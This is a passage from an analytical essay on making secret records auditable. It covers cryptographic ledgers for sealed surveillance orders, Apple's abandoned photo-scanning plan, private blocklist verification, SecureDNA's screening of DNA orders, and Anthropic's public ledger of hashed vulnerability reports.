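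They also object that AUDIT's proofs show only that an agency knows what an order says, not that it complied. They are partly right, because the prototype proves nothing about dates or the amount of data, but the proof that two addresses match does show compliance on that point.

### False records and missing records

All these schemes check records, which can be falsified. An agency could log a request for one account and send the company a request for another, or log nothing at all. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot make a ledger match reality, but they argue that the company would see the difference and could report it to the judge. They add that the company would have a reason to do so, because it would otherwise look careless or complicit. An agency could report a dishonest company in the same way.

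Panwar and colleagues doubt that companies would report an agency that could punish them. They cite a Justice Department inspector general's report, which found that phone company employees had given the FBI records in response to spoken requests and emails, without legal process. The employees believed that the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations, so they would have had no reason to report a crime.

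That case is just as much a problem for SAMPL, which assumes that agencies and companies do not deal with each other directly. An employee who reads out phone records to an FBI agent bypasses the Enforcer, and the ledger shows no irregularity.

Frankle and colleagues leave it to the courts to deal with collusion between an agency and a company. When prosecutors use the data at trial, the judge should check that the ledger contains the right entries. This may work for ordinary crime, but the check would never happen for data that stays inside intelligence agencies permanently, as they note national security surveillance data may.

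A stronger approach makes access impossible without a record. Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, criticise earlier ledger schemes for not doing this. Their design stores users' secret keys in encrypted form, and a changing committee holds shares of the key that decrypts them. The committee helps an agency only after seeing proof of a valid warrant, and the request leaves a trace on the ledger. An auditor can later examine the surveillance decisions and tell the public about abuse.

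The design is not yet practical because its encrypted messages are too large. It also requires every user to deposit a secret that others can unlock, which many security researchers oppose. The same principle would be less intrusive for AI chips, because a chip that loads only logged specifications serves the committee's function without access to anyone's messages.

### Bad rules and missed deadlines

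An order can follow a bad rule perfectly. Under AUDIT, outsiders may discover this when the court opens the order and they can compare it with public law. Under the scheme of Goldwasser and Park, the rule may stay secret indefinitely. A rule that permits everything would pass every test, and its proofs would look the same as those for a strict rule. Goldwasser and Park claim properties about the records and the secrecy of the rule, not its fairness. An authority could also prove that its hidden rule meets some public requirement, though this is harder for a formal safety specification than for a list of signatures.

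The problem is worse when nobody independent approves the order. The FBI can demand certain customer records through national security letters, which it issues without a judge. Panwar and colleagues propose that the FBI post its own order and that the Enforcer check that the order covers only the kinds of data the law allows. The Enforcer could not check whether the letter concerned a real threat, because the law leaves that to the FBI. The same limit would apply to an authority that both writes and approves a secret AI specification.

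Someone also has to make the authority open its commitments on time. AUDIT publishes each deadline, which should keep judges from forgetting, but it gives outsiders no way to open an order. A judge can refuse to open one just by saying so. If courts refused thousands of requests a year with the same stock sentence, each refusal would be visible, but few people would pay attention. Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed software vulnerabilities offers a practical test of opening deadlines.

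If a court using AUDIT loses its files, the agency may hold the only copy of the order and its salt, and it may not want to produce them. SAMPL instead puts the encrypted order on the ledger, along with commitments to the keys, so outsiders can check that a judge who hands over the keys has provided the right ones. Nobody can remove the order from the ledger, so it survives the loss of the court's files, but anyone who steals a key can read it.

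### No known adopters

There is no public sign that any court or agency has adopted AUDIT, SAMPL or the scheme of Goldwasser and Park. Frankle and colleagues tested AUDIT on made-up data, and Panwar and colleagues tested SAMPL with 500 invented users on four desktop computers. In a later paper, Fetzer and colleagues still described such ledger schemes as proposals. Frankle and colleagues expected courts to be cautious and offered ways to reveal less, such as hiding which judge had posted an entry.

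The known abuses came to light in other ways. Inspectors general inside the government, who could read files the public could not, found that the FBI had issued national security letters that broke legal limits and had obtained records from outside the dates it had requested. In 2018 the National Security Agency's inspector general reported deficiencies in foreign intelligence surveillance that could affect Americans' privacy.

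## Secret lists of forbidden images and DNA sequences

Unlike a sealed court order, which concerns particular accounts for a limited time, a blocklist applies to everybody who uses a service, and its operator may want to keep it secret permanently. Cryptographers have worked out how outsiders might check two such lists. The first holds fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse, which a company would compare with its users' photos. The second holds DNA sequences that laboratories should refuse to make without special permission.

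Neither operator can publish its list. People who share abuse images could use the image list to find out which of their files would set off an alarm, and the DNA list would reveal which sequences are hazardous. But each system must return an answer for every photo or order it checks, so anyone who sees the answers can test the list without reading it, which is a kind of test that readers of a court's ledger don't have.

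### Apple's plan for photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that when users uploaded photos to iCloud Photos, its devices would check them against a list of known child abuse images. Apple (2021) explained that it could not compile the list itself, because in the United States the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally possess such images. Child safety organisations would instead send Apple a perceptual hash of each image. Unlike SHA-256, a perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone resizes, crops or converts a picture. Apple's version was called NeuralHash.

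The system had five steps.

1. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations have submitted from countries under different governments.
2. It encrypts these hashes and includes them in the operating system, which is the same for all users worldwide.
3. When a user uploads a photo, the device computes its NeuralHash, compares it with the encrypted list and attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo. The device cannot tell whether the photo matched.
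4. Once an account has about 30 matching photos, Apple's servers can decrypt the vouchers for those photos. Each contains a small copy of the picture.
5. A second perceptual hash checks the copies, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

The threshold in step 4 relies on what Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* calls threshold secret sharing. The usual method hides a key as a point on a curve and hands out other points as shares. Thirty points are enough to determine a suitably chosen curve, just as two determine a straight line, so anyone with 30 shares can recover the key. Someone with only 29 learns nothing about it.

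Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches with NCMEC's list. It then assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. At that rate, if false matches are independent, a user would need nearly six million photos before the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 false matches rose to one in a trillion. False matches may not be independent for someone who has hundreds of near-identical pictures. More importantly, the calculation covers only accidental matches. If somebody had put a protest leaflet on the list, a photo of that leaflet would count as a correct match.

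### What else could be on the list

Apple accepted that the organisations might send it hashes of other images, by mistake or because a government had forced them to, and that it could not inspect the originals. It offered to publish the root hash of the encrypted list for each version of the operating system, so that users could compare it with the one shown on their devices. An auditor could also visit Apple and see technical proof that the list contained exactly the hashes the organisations had in common. Each organisation would only have to vouch for the list it had sent, without giving the auditor any images or hashes.

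These checks would have shown that Apple had added nothing of its own, but not that the organisations had sent only abuse images, since the auditor would not have seen the images either.

In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk re-examined the plan and classified the criticism it received. No technical feature limited the list to child abuse material, so someone could have used the same system to look for political material. Apple said it would refuse such requests, but critics pointed to concessions it had already made to governments. Canetti and colleagues also note that Apple never specified the details of the audit.

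Critics dispute Apple's claim that every device would receive the same list, because nothing in the cryptography prevents the server from giving one user a different list. Apple argued that it ships one signed operating system to everyone and that researchers can inspect the code. That seems a reasonable safeguard against targeting, but it depends on how Apple distributes its software. A user comparing root hashes would also have to rely on Apple for both, one from its website and one from its settings screen. Apple could have strengthened the comparison by having outside cosigners sign each root, as in the certificate and key logs.

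The rule about two governments would stop a single government from adding an image through an organisation it controls. It would not stop two cooperating governments, and it would do little to prevent honest mistakes if one organisation copied entries from the other. Apple's other safeguard was its reviewers, who would see that a flagged leaflet was not an abuse image and would not report it. Anyone misusing the list would therefore have had to coerce the reviewers too, which is a real obstacle, but outsiders could not have checked what the reviewers did.

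Canetti and colleagues also found a privacy problem that they believe nobody had discussed in several years of debate about the plan. To save storage, Apple encrypts each photo with a key derived from the photo itself, so identical files are also identical when encrypted. If Bob passes the threshold and Apple sees one of his photos, Apple can find everyone else who stores exactly the same file. That includes Alice, whom the threshold was supposed to protect because she has only one match. The matching protocol and the storage system each worked as designed, and the problem appeared only when Canetti and colleagues studied them together.

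Apple never deployed the system.

### Three proofs about a hidden list

Apple's 2021 plan gave users no good way to check who had approved the list of forbidden images, whether a certain lawful picture was on it, or whether the system had ever flagged them by mistake. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed a cryptographic protocol for each of these checks.

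| Protocol | What the public can verify | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Outside groups approved the hash list | Whether the groups judged correctly |
| Proof of absence | A particular lawful item is not on the list | Everything nobody has asked about |
| Later notice | A user wrongly matched eventually finds out | Why the list produced the match |

The first protocol has to show that Apple, or whichever company runs the system, made the encrypted list on a phone from the hashes an outside group approved. The encrypted list reveals nothing about those hashes, so without this proof the group's signature is not useful to the phone's owner. Apple would have shown this privately to an auditor, whereas Scheffler and colleagues want anyone to be able to verify it.

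The choice of groups matters more than the cryptography. A civil liberties group would be the most useful sceptic, but the American rule that Apple cites bars it from possessing the images. It could approve the procedure or confirm that several child safety organisations agreed on each entry, but it would have to take the contents on trust.

In the second protocol, the company must prove that an item is not on the list without revealing what is. A directory like CONIKS does something similar when it proves that a name is not registered. A simple way to do this for a blocklist starts with a keyed function. Let H(x) be the hash of picture x, mapped to an element of a mathematical group, and let k be the company's secret key. The list on the phone holds H(x)^k for every forbidden picture x. If a newspaper asks about its own photo y, the check works as follows.

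1. The company computes v = H(y)^k.
2. It publishes v with a proof that it used the same k as for the list. The VRF proof described earlier does this.
3. The newspaper checks the proof and searches the list on its phone for v.
4. If v is missing, the photo is not on the list.

This check also depends on the published root hash, because the phone's copy must be the same one everybody has. The proof covers only one hash value, so it would still succeed if the list contained an altered version of the photo with a different hash.

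The newspaper also learns from a refusal, because a photo that the company declines to prove absent may be on the list. The newspaper wants to know this, but someone who submitted an abuse image would learn the same thing. Scheffler and colleagues limit their protocol to "particular lawful content", so someone has to decide beforehand that the content is lawful. For a photo, a person can usually decide by looking at it.

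The third protocol deals with errors that the user never sees. Under Apple's plan, if reviewers found that 30 matches were all innocent, they would pass the case to engineers. Apple describes no step for telling the user, although an employee would have looked at the user's private photos. With the protocol by Scheffler and colleagues, the user would eventually find out. The delay helps the company because immediate notice would help anyone probing the list to learn quickly which pictures match. Even from a late notice, the user learns that a harmless photo has the same hash as something on the list.

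Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs for private matching. They also say technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The phone's owner would still depend on the company's software to run the checks, as WhatsApp users do.

### Evidence that a blocked user can show to others

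Apple's system would have reported users to the company without telling them. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues at Google considered a different arrangement, in which the device tells its user that an item is on a list and blocks it or shows a warning. Their 2023 paper, *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, separates the curators who decide what is harmful from the enforcer, the company that answers queries. It presents two versions of the protocol, one faster and one that takes less space.

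When an item matches, the device receives a curator's signature on the entry and a Merkle inclusion proof. The signature shows who added the entry, and the proof shows that the entry is in the same list everyone else has. If the match seems wrong, the user can give this evidence and the blocked item to a judge, a journalist or anyone else, who can verify the complaint using only public information. Thomas and colleagues call such people unprivileged auditors. They also want privileged auditors, similar to named reviewers, who could see the whole list and the original harmful material.

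If a curator adds a lawful pamphlet to the list, the first reader whose phone blocks it gets a signed statement that this curator declared the pamphlet harmful, and the curator can't deny it. Thomas and colleagues accept that nothing can stop curators from adding harmless items, so they assume a dishonest curator would prefer not to be caught. This deterrent works only if someone tries to open the pamphlet and complains. It would not work under Apple's plan, where the user never received an answer.

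They also use ordinary cryptographic hashes instead of perceptual ones. Other researchers have repeatedly made harmless images that match a perceptual hash, which would let an attacker get an innocent person's files blocked. With SHA-256, only an exact copy matches, so a small change to a file is enough to evade the list. Losing some detection may be worthwhile for a list that people must be able to contest.

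Telling users lets anyone probe the list, including people with bad intentions. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a phishing gang that poses as an ordinary user to check which of its pages are already on the list. Signal, a messaging app whose code is mostly open, keeps its spam filter closed for similar reasons. Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should deploy their protocols.

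### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. A few sequences would help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so a company needs to check each order against a list of hazards. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, compare this screening to printers' refusal to copy banknotes. They point out that extracting the banknote rules from a printer does no harm, whereas exposing information about biological threats does. Customers' orders must also stay private, because they may contain trade secrets.

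SecureDNA is a free, fully automated system for screening DNA orders that the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland launched in late 2022. Its software cuts each order into short overlapping windows, so that splitting a hazard across orders is less likely to hide it. The system handles orders of 30 base pairs or more. If a window starts at every position, an order of 1,000 bases contains 971 windows of 30 bases.

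An ordinary hash of the windows would protect neither side, because sequences of 30 bases are short enough to guess. SecureDNA therefore uses a keyed hash and splits the key among several key servers, so nobody without the key can test a guess alone. This arrangement is called a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function, "oblivious" because the sequences stay hidden from the key servers.

The usual construction can be shown with small numbers. Suppose a window hashes to 4 and the secret key is 7. Its keyed hash is 4^7 modulo 23, the remainder after dividing 4^7 by 23, which is 8. No single server has the key. Instead, three key servers hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, which are points on a line, modulo 11, that passes through 7 at zero. Any two shares are enough to compute the keyed hash.

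1. The synthesis company picks a random number, 3, and computes 4^3, which leaves 18. It sends 18 to two of the key servers.
2. The first server raises 18 to the power of its share, 10, and returns 9. The second raises it to the power of 2 and returns 2.
3. The company combines the answers as 9² ÷ 2. Since 81 leaves 12, the result is 6.
4. It removes its random number by raising 6 to the power of 4, which leaves 8. This is the keyed hash.
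5. It sends 8 to the database, which contains the keyed hashes of hazardous windows, and learns whether 8 is there.

Raising to the power of 4 undoes raising to the power of 3 because exponents here repeat after 11, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11. Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits, so nobody can work backwards by trial and error.

A key server receives only 18, which could come from any window because the company chose the random number. The database operator receives the 8 but can't test guesses against it without the key.

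| Party | What it has | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis company | The customer's order | Hazards that are not in the order |
| Each key server | One share of the key | The order or the list |
| Hashed database | Keyed hashes of the hazards | The order or the original sequences |
| Curator | The readable list of hazards | The orders |

Dividing knowledge this way still requires trusting someone. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the Foundation generates the hashing key, sets up the certificates the system depends on and releases the software, and they describe it as the only root of trust. The key servers can't misuse the key unless enough of them cooperate, but the Foundation had the whole key at the start. AUDIT's setup has a similar weakness.

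Outsiders can check less about the hazard list than about the cryptography. A customer whose harmless order is rejected will notice and can complain. If the list omits a hazard, an order for it goes through and nobody receives an unexpected answer.

### Signed permission to order a hazard

Some laboratories have good reasons to order hazardous DNA, such as developing a vaccine. SecureDNA handles these orders with exemption certificates, which Sherman and colleagues call exemption-list tokens. Each certificate permits a particular customer to order particular sequences.

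Suppose Dr Okafor's laboratory studies a dangerous virus. The Foundation holds the root key for exemptions and signs a certificate for an intermediate body, which signs one for the laboratory's biosafety officer. The officer then signs a token for Dr Okafor. Every certificate contains a type, an identifier, the holder's name, email address and public key, the issuer's details, and its start and end dates. When Dr Okafor places an order, the synthesis company follows the signatures back to the root and confirms that the token covers the flagged sequences. A separate service checks that the person using the token is its holder. If a token must be cancelled early, the Foundation gives the key servers and the database a list of revoked tokens.

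The Foundation runs separate certificate chains for exemptions, synthesis companies and the system's own servers, so a thief who stole a synthesis company's key could not use it to grant exemptions.

A forged or careless exemption would allow the orders that the system exists to stop, so exemptions are good candidates for a transparency log. Each entry could show the issuing officer's identifier and the validity dates, while keeping the customer's name and the sequences in a salted commitment. Biosafety officers could then look for exemptions issued in their names without their knowledge, and outsiders could count exemptions and spot an officer who issued an unusual number. For the log to work, synthesis companies would have to reject unlogged tokens. If there were few exemptions, the log might still reveal that a small laboratory had begun work on something dangerous.

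Each exemption has an identifiable issuer and customer who know it exists. This makes exemptions easier to check than the hazard list, whose entries have no owner outside the organisation that maintains it.

### Tests of SecureDNA

Baum and colleagues tested the system's operational performance and specificity, meaning how well it avoids flagging harmless DNA, on 67 million base pairs that providers in the United States, Europe and China had synthesised. Real orders from three regions are a better test of this than invented sequences. But ordinary orders probably contain few hazards, so they provide little evidence about what the list misses.

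Cryptographers had already published rigorous proofs about the keyed hashing. Sherman and colleagues instead studied the messages that the parts of the system exchange. They found that the descriptions of the surrounding protocols were incomplete, so they reconstructed the protocols partly from the public source code of version 1.0.8. They then used a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run, including with an attacker on the network. Such searches can find mistakes that people overlook for years. In 1995, Gavin Lowe used one to find a flaw in a well-known login protocol from 1978.

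Their main finding was that the authentication protocol, which was supposed to let both sides identify each other, worked in only one direction, so the key servers and the database could not reliably tell who was querying them. This mattered because the system protects the hazard list by limiting each company's queries, and it cannot reliably enforce those limits without knowing which company is asking. A second weakness was in the system's ability to detect altered answers, though the software as written did not allow the situation in which this would matter. The researchers reported both problems to the SecureDNA team before publishing, and version 1.1.0 adopted their corrected authentication protocol.

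The team told Sherman and colleagues that it also relies on monitoring to detect and respond to unusual behaviour, using code they had not seen. The monitoring may well be effective, but outsiders cannot assess it. Sherman and colleagues found the authentication problem because the code for that part was public. They did not study the contents of the hazard list.

The two groups disagreed about how much the list's secrecy matters. SecureDNA's developers said it matters mainly for the few hazards discovered recently, because public documents already describe most known hazards. They cared more about keeping customers' orders private, partly because companies would otherwise not adopt the system. Sherman and colleagues considered the list's secrecy an important goal because the system also screens for selected variants of known hazards. They remarked that a much simpler design would suffice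 if the list did not have to be secret.

If the developers are right, the curator could publish the names of the well-known pathogens the list covers while keeping the sequences, the variants and any new hazards secret. Outsiders could then object if a pathogen was missing, but they would still have to trust the curator to have turned each name into the right sequences.

### Every test reveals something

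A yes-or-no answer about one item reveals little, but someone who can ask enough questions can reconstruct much of the list. The operator therefore has to limit queries, including those from people looking for abuses.

Outsiders checking a secret list for misuse often need more queries than attackers do. The phishing gang in the example by Thomas and colleagues has perhaps 50 pages, so it can learn everything it wants to know with 50 queries. A newspaper that suspects political censorship does not know which pictures to test. If 10 of the 10,000 news photos in an archive are on a secret list of abuse images, each photo the newspaper picks at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on the list.

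| Photos tested | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 10% |
| 1,000 | About 65% |
| 3,000 | About 97% |

With a limit of 100 queries, the gang would still be fully informed, but the newspaper would almost certainly miss the censorship. The newspaper could ask its readers to run some of the queries, but a gang can also open many accounts.

An operator can limit each person's queries only if it knows who is asking, which is why the weakness in SecureDNA's authentication mattered. But a critic who suspects the government of adding political material to a list may not want to give their name before asking about it. Cryptographic methods make it possible to issue anonymous tickets, each good for one query, but somebody still has to decide who gets them and how many.

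The operator of an image list could avoid most of this by publishing a proof, before anyone asks, that the list contains none of the pictures in a large public collection of lawful images, such as a newspaper archive. An honest operator would lose nothing by confirming that lawful pictures are absent. If it could not produce the proof, the public would know that at least one of the pictures was on the list. The newspaper would not need to reveal its suspicions or use up any queries. But a government that wanted to suppress a new photo could add it after the proof was published, so the operator would have to publish a new proof for each version of the list.

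The same approach could show that SecureDNA's list leaves out common harmless genes, which would reassure customers that nobody was using it to block a competitor's research. It does not help find hazards missing from the list. To find one, a tester has to submit a hazardous sequence, and a successful test reveals a dangerous sequence that the system would allow. The tester should report this privately, so the public would see at most that the curator had released a new version of the list. Named reviewers with a larger query allowance are better suited to this than the public, provided that they can say publicly how many gaps they found and how long the curator took to fix them.

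Chips that enforced a confidential safety specification could be tested in the same way. Each time a chip accepted or refused a program, its owner would learn something about the specification. An honest researcher or an attacker could discover that it allowed a program it should forbid. The authority could limit how many refused programs a chip would consider in a day, but a company with 10,000 chips would have 10,000 times the allowance of a university with one.

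## Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed software vulnerabilities

Since May 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has run a public ledger of flaws that Claude finds in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A list of dangerous DNA sequences may never be safe to publish, but the details of a software flaw lose most of their danger once users have installed a fix, so whoever finds a flaw can promise to publish it by a deadline. The ledger's entries record findings rather than approvals, but they are commitments to documents that would reveal hazards, and outsiders have been able to compare them with Anthropic's promises.

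### Why a flaw has to stay secret for a time

A good report describes what is wrong with the software and how to trigger it. The people who maintain the code need this information, but so does an attacker. For example, Ghost, a program for running websites, had a flaw that let strangers read a site's database and steal the administrator's key. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-20787 · Ghost · Ghost* (2026), attackers used the flaw in an automated campaign that affected more than 700 domains.

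The danger continues after the maintainers release a fix, because users take time to install it and attackers can work backwards from the changed code. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding flaws, could write a working attack from a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. The model wrote one of its attacks on Linux in less than a day, at a cost of under $2,000.

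Security researchers usually report a vulnerability to the maintainers privately, wait for a fix or a deadline, and then publish. During the wait, the maintainers have the full report but the public knows nothing about it.

### From 15 hashes to a running ledger

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. They could describe only a few because more than 99% were still unfixed, and they accepted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. So they published 15 SHA-3 hashes, each of a report or of a program that demonstrates a flaw, and promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

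They also said in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". Outsiders could not easily check the deadline either, because the list of hashes gave no reporting dates. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complained that the public had seen only selected successes and did not know how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. The fifteen hashes could not be used to work out that rate, because they covered only chosen successes.

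Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May. The next day, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to a security mailing list that "disclosed" on the page meant that the maintainers had received a report, not that the public could read it. The ledger still uses the word this way. According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger was several times larger by November.

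| | 22–23 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers issued | 88 flaws had one | 733 |

The 733 identifiers consist of 230 from CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, and 503 from GitHub's own list. One flaw can have an identifier from each. Outside security firms checked 1,862 of the 5,087 findings before the maintainers received them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check.

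The ledger covers only part of what Claude has found. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that companies with special access to Mythos models found at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems between April and July, while Anthropic found 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. The companies' findings do not go into the ledger, and Anthropic decides which of its own do. Nothing pushes Anthropic to log everything, because maintainers have no reason to refuse unlogged reports the way browsers refuse unlogged certificates.

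### What an entry contains

Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash, 128 characters long, of a text file in a fixed format. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents:

- the finding's identifier, its title and the project's name;
- the dates when Claude discovered the flaw and when Anthropic created the record;
- the kind of flaw, its location and the version of the code;
- the severity according to Claude and according to the security firm;
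- a description, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the failure;
- a SHA-256 hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw.

The file is in JSON, a standard format that pairs each field's name with its value. The fields are in alphabetical order with no spaces between them, and "null" marks anything unknown or left out. For a flaw in the data compression library c-blosc2, the file begins like this:

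```
{"ant_id":"ANT-2026-BH289AV8","bug_class":"Heap Buffer Overflow", ...
```

Every field has a name, so nobody can open the commitment differently by moving text from one field to the next. The file includes only a hash of the demonstration program, so Anthropic can publish a report and keep the program private.

The public sees more of each entry as time passes.

| Stage | What the public can see |
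|---|---|
| Before the maintainers have a report | Hash and commitment date |
| After they have received it | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project and kind of flaw, and a page called a finding card |

On 2 November, the newest entry was dated 1 November and had the hash 7a7d464d009b… and the status "pre-disclosure". Claude and a security firm had both rated the entry below it "high". A reader could tell that some project had a serious flaw, but not which project.

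### Checking an opened entry

A reader can check an opened entry in four steps.

1. Download the committed file, preimage.json, from the finding card.
2. Compute its hash, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-512 preimage.json`.
3. Compare the result with the ledger entry, ideally in a copy saved before Anthropic opened it.
4. Read the file, and compare it with the card and with the project's own account of the fix.

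Copying the text from the card instead of downloading the file would not work, because the card displays it with extra spaces and line breaks. The saved copy in step 3 matters because the card and the ledger are both on Anthropic's website. A match between them shows only that the website is consistent, not when the hash first appeared there.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) is an example of an opened entry. Six of the file's 15 fields are null, including the location, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the failure. According to the one-sentence description, part of the library reads a number without checking that it is within bounds, so the program can write outside its own memory. Claude found this by reading the code, and nobody had yet triggered the failure by running it. So the hash commits Anthropic to one sentence and a title. That was enough to identify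 the flaw, but a log of safety specifications would need a rule against entries with this many gaps.

### Withdrawn, duplicate and corrected entries

Anthropic's rules forbid removing a hash from the ledger. What else stays visible depends on whether Anthropic had already opened the entry.

| Change | Entry still hidden | Entry already opened |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Hash and date stay, crossed out | Identifier and advisories stay, with the date and usually the reason |
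| Duplicate of another finding | Only hash and date stay | Identifier stays, with a link to the other finding if it has an entry |
| Publication cancelled | Does not arise | Hash and identifiers stay, but the report and committed file disappear |

Corrections also stay visible. If Anthropic lists the wrong advisory for a flaw, it crosses out the advisory number instead of deleting it. A wrong patch date stays on the card's timeline, in an entry worded as a correction. When a security firm changes its severity rating, the card shows the new rating next to the committed one.

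Anthropic had committed to two findings that turned out to describe the same flaw in Ghost. It added the word "MERGED" to the opened entry for one of them, *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · tryghost/ghost* (2026), kept the original hash and named the other finding. A reader can compare the two descriptions and judge whether the merger was right.

Nobody outside can do this for an entry that Anthropic withdraws while it is still hidden. Anthropic may have retracted the finding, learned that somebody else had already reported the flaw, or edited the details, which creates a new hash and a new entry. The crossed-out line looks the same in all three cases, and nothing links an edited entry to its replacement. Under the same rule, an authority could log a lax safety specification, withdraw it after a few months and never have to show it. To prevent this, a log of approvals would have to require the authority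 to open withdrawn entries too, at least to a named reviewer.

### Dates from the company's own records

In the ledger's first version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it listed hashes so that each finding's "existence and commitment date can be proved". Anthropic weakened this claim in the November version, where the commitment date "comes from our records" and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first posted it on the page.

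A hash proves that a document existed by the time someone outside Anthropic saw the hash. For any earlier date, outsiders have to trust Anthropic. The c-blosc2 entry has a commitment date of 9 April, but the ledger opened on 22 May, 43 days later. The maintainers had released a fix on 27 March, before both dates. For the Ghost flaw, the merged entry has a commitment date of 8 May, but Positive Technologies dates the flaw's publication to 18 February. Neither hash can therefore show that Claude found the flaw before other people knew about it.

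A hash saved by an outsider could matter in a dispute over who found a flaw first. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 opened findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Claude may have found some of these independently. A hash that an outsider had saved before the fix would prove it, but an internal date would not.

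Anthropic could have come closer to this by posting hashes promptly. Its early description, *Disclosure ledger*, said that the company published each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once a security firm had validated the finding. But Garrity found no updates for more than three months after the launch, and then a large batch. The delay also made the recorded opening dates unreliable, because they did not match the days when the findings appeared in the ledger.

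### How guessable an entry is

The committed file has no salt, so an attacker can test guesses against the hash. Two fields happen to make this difficult. The identifier ends in eight characters, which seem to come from a set of 32 (the digits and all letters except I, L, O and U). If Anthropic picks them at random, there are 32^8, or about 1.1 × 10^12, possibilities, and the public does not see the identifier until the entry opens. The file also includes the time Anthropic created the record, to the second, which has 86,400 possible values for each day.

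An attacker who guessed every other field correctly would still need about 9.5 × 10^16 hashes to try all the identifiers and times for one day, which would take 26 hours at 10^12 hashes a second. A stranger would have to repeat this search for every possible wording of the title and description, and so has almost no chance of succeeding.

Guessing the hashed file is much easier for someone with a leaked copy of the report, which contains the identifier and most of the text. The main unknown is the creation time, and a month has only about 2.6 million seconds, so a laptop could quickly try them all and confirm that the leaked report is genuine. The maintainers could find their own entry in the same way, which is useful because the c-blosc2 report gives an identifier but no hash. Anthropic could keep this benefit and prevent the guessing by adding a random salt to each file and sending the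 salt to the maintainers separately from the report.

### Who keeps copies

Anthropic hosts the ledger and can change it at any time. Each version has a revision number and a checksum, which is a SHA-3-512 hash of the data behind the page. The version of 2 November was revision 40. Anyone who saved a version's checksum can tell whether Anthropic has since altered the data under the same revision number.

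Outsiders cannot tell from the checksum whether revision 40 contains everything in revision 39. A Merkle tree with consistency proofs would let them check this, but Anthropic does not describe anything like it. A tree is hardly necessary, though, because 7,349 hashes of 64 bytes take up only about 470 kilobytes. A volunteer could download the list every day and check that no hash had vanished. The volunteer could also publish a signed copy to put a reliable date on each hash.

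It is unclear whether anyone does this. The outside copies that are easy to find are accidental. Coopersmith's email preserves the totals from the first days. A site that republishes pages from the technology forum Hacker News has part of the original dashboard, including Anthropic's claim about provable dates, which is no longer on the dashboard. Garrity's posts also record counts, but not the hashes.

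### Counting overdue openings

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026), Patrick Garrity checked whether Anthropic was following its policy of publishing the details of ledger entries after 90 days. He counted ten hidden findings that had passed this limit and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and therefore has a commercial interest in the subject.

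He did not need to know what any of the flaws were. An entry dated 1 March that is still closed on 9 June is ten days past the 90-day deadline. Readers of AUDIT's proposed ledger of court orders could check for late entries in the same way. His count is only approximate, because the 90 days run from the day the maintainers receive the report, and hidden entries show the commitment and discovery dates but not that day. For c-blosc2, the report went out 13 days before the commitment date.

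Garrity also found that the policy gave conflicting deadlines. Anthropic promised details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but also said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Suppose maintainers receive a report on 1 March and release a fix on 21 March. The details are due on 21 March under the first rule and on 5 May under the second. Both rules could hold if Anthropic meant to publish a short notice first and the full report later, but it did not explain this. If there is no fix, the deadline is 30 May, or 13 June with a 14-day extension, and Anthropic reserved the right to change it in extenuating circumstances.

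### What happened to the overdue entries

Garrity wrote in June that the next 30 days would be "the real test", but Anthropic did not update the ledger in that time. After the batch of updates at the end of the summer, he counted 2,736 entries.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
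| Duplicate | 2 |

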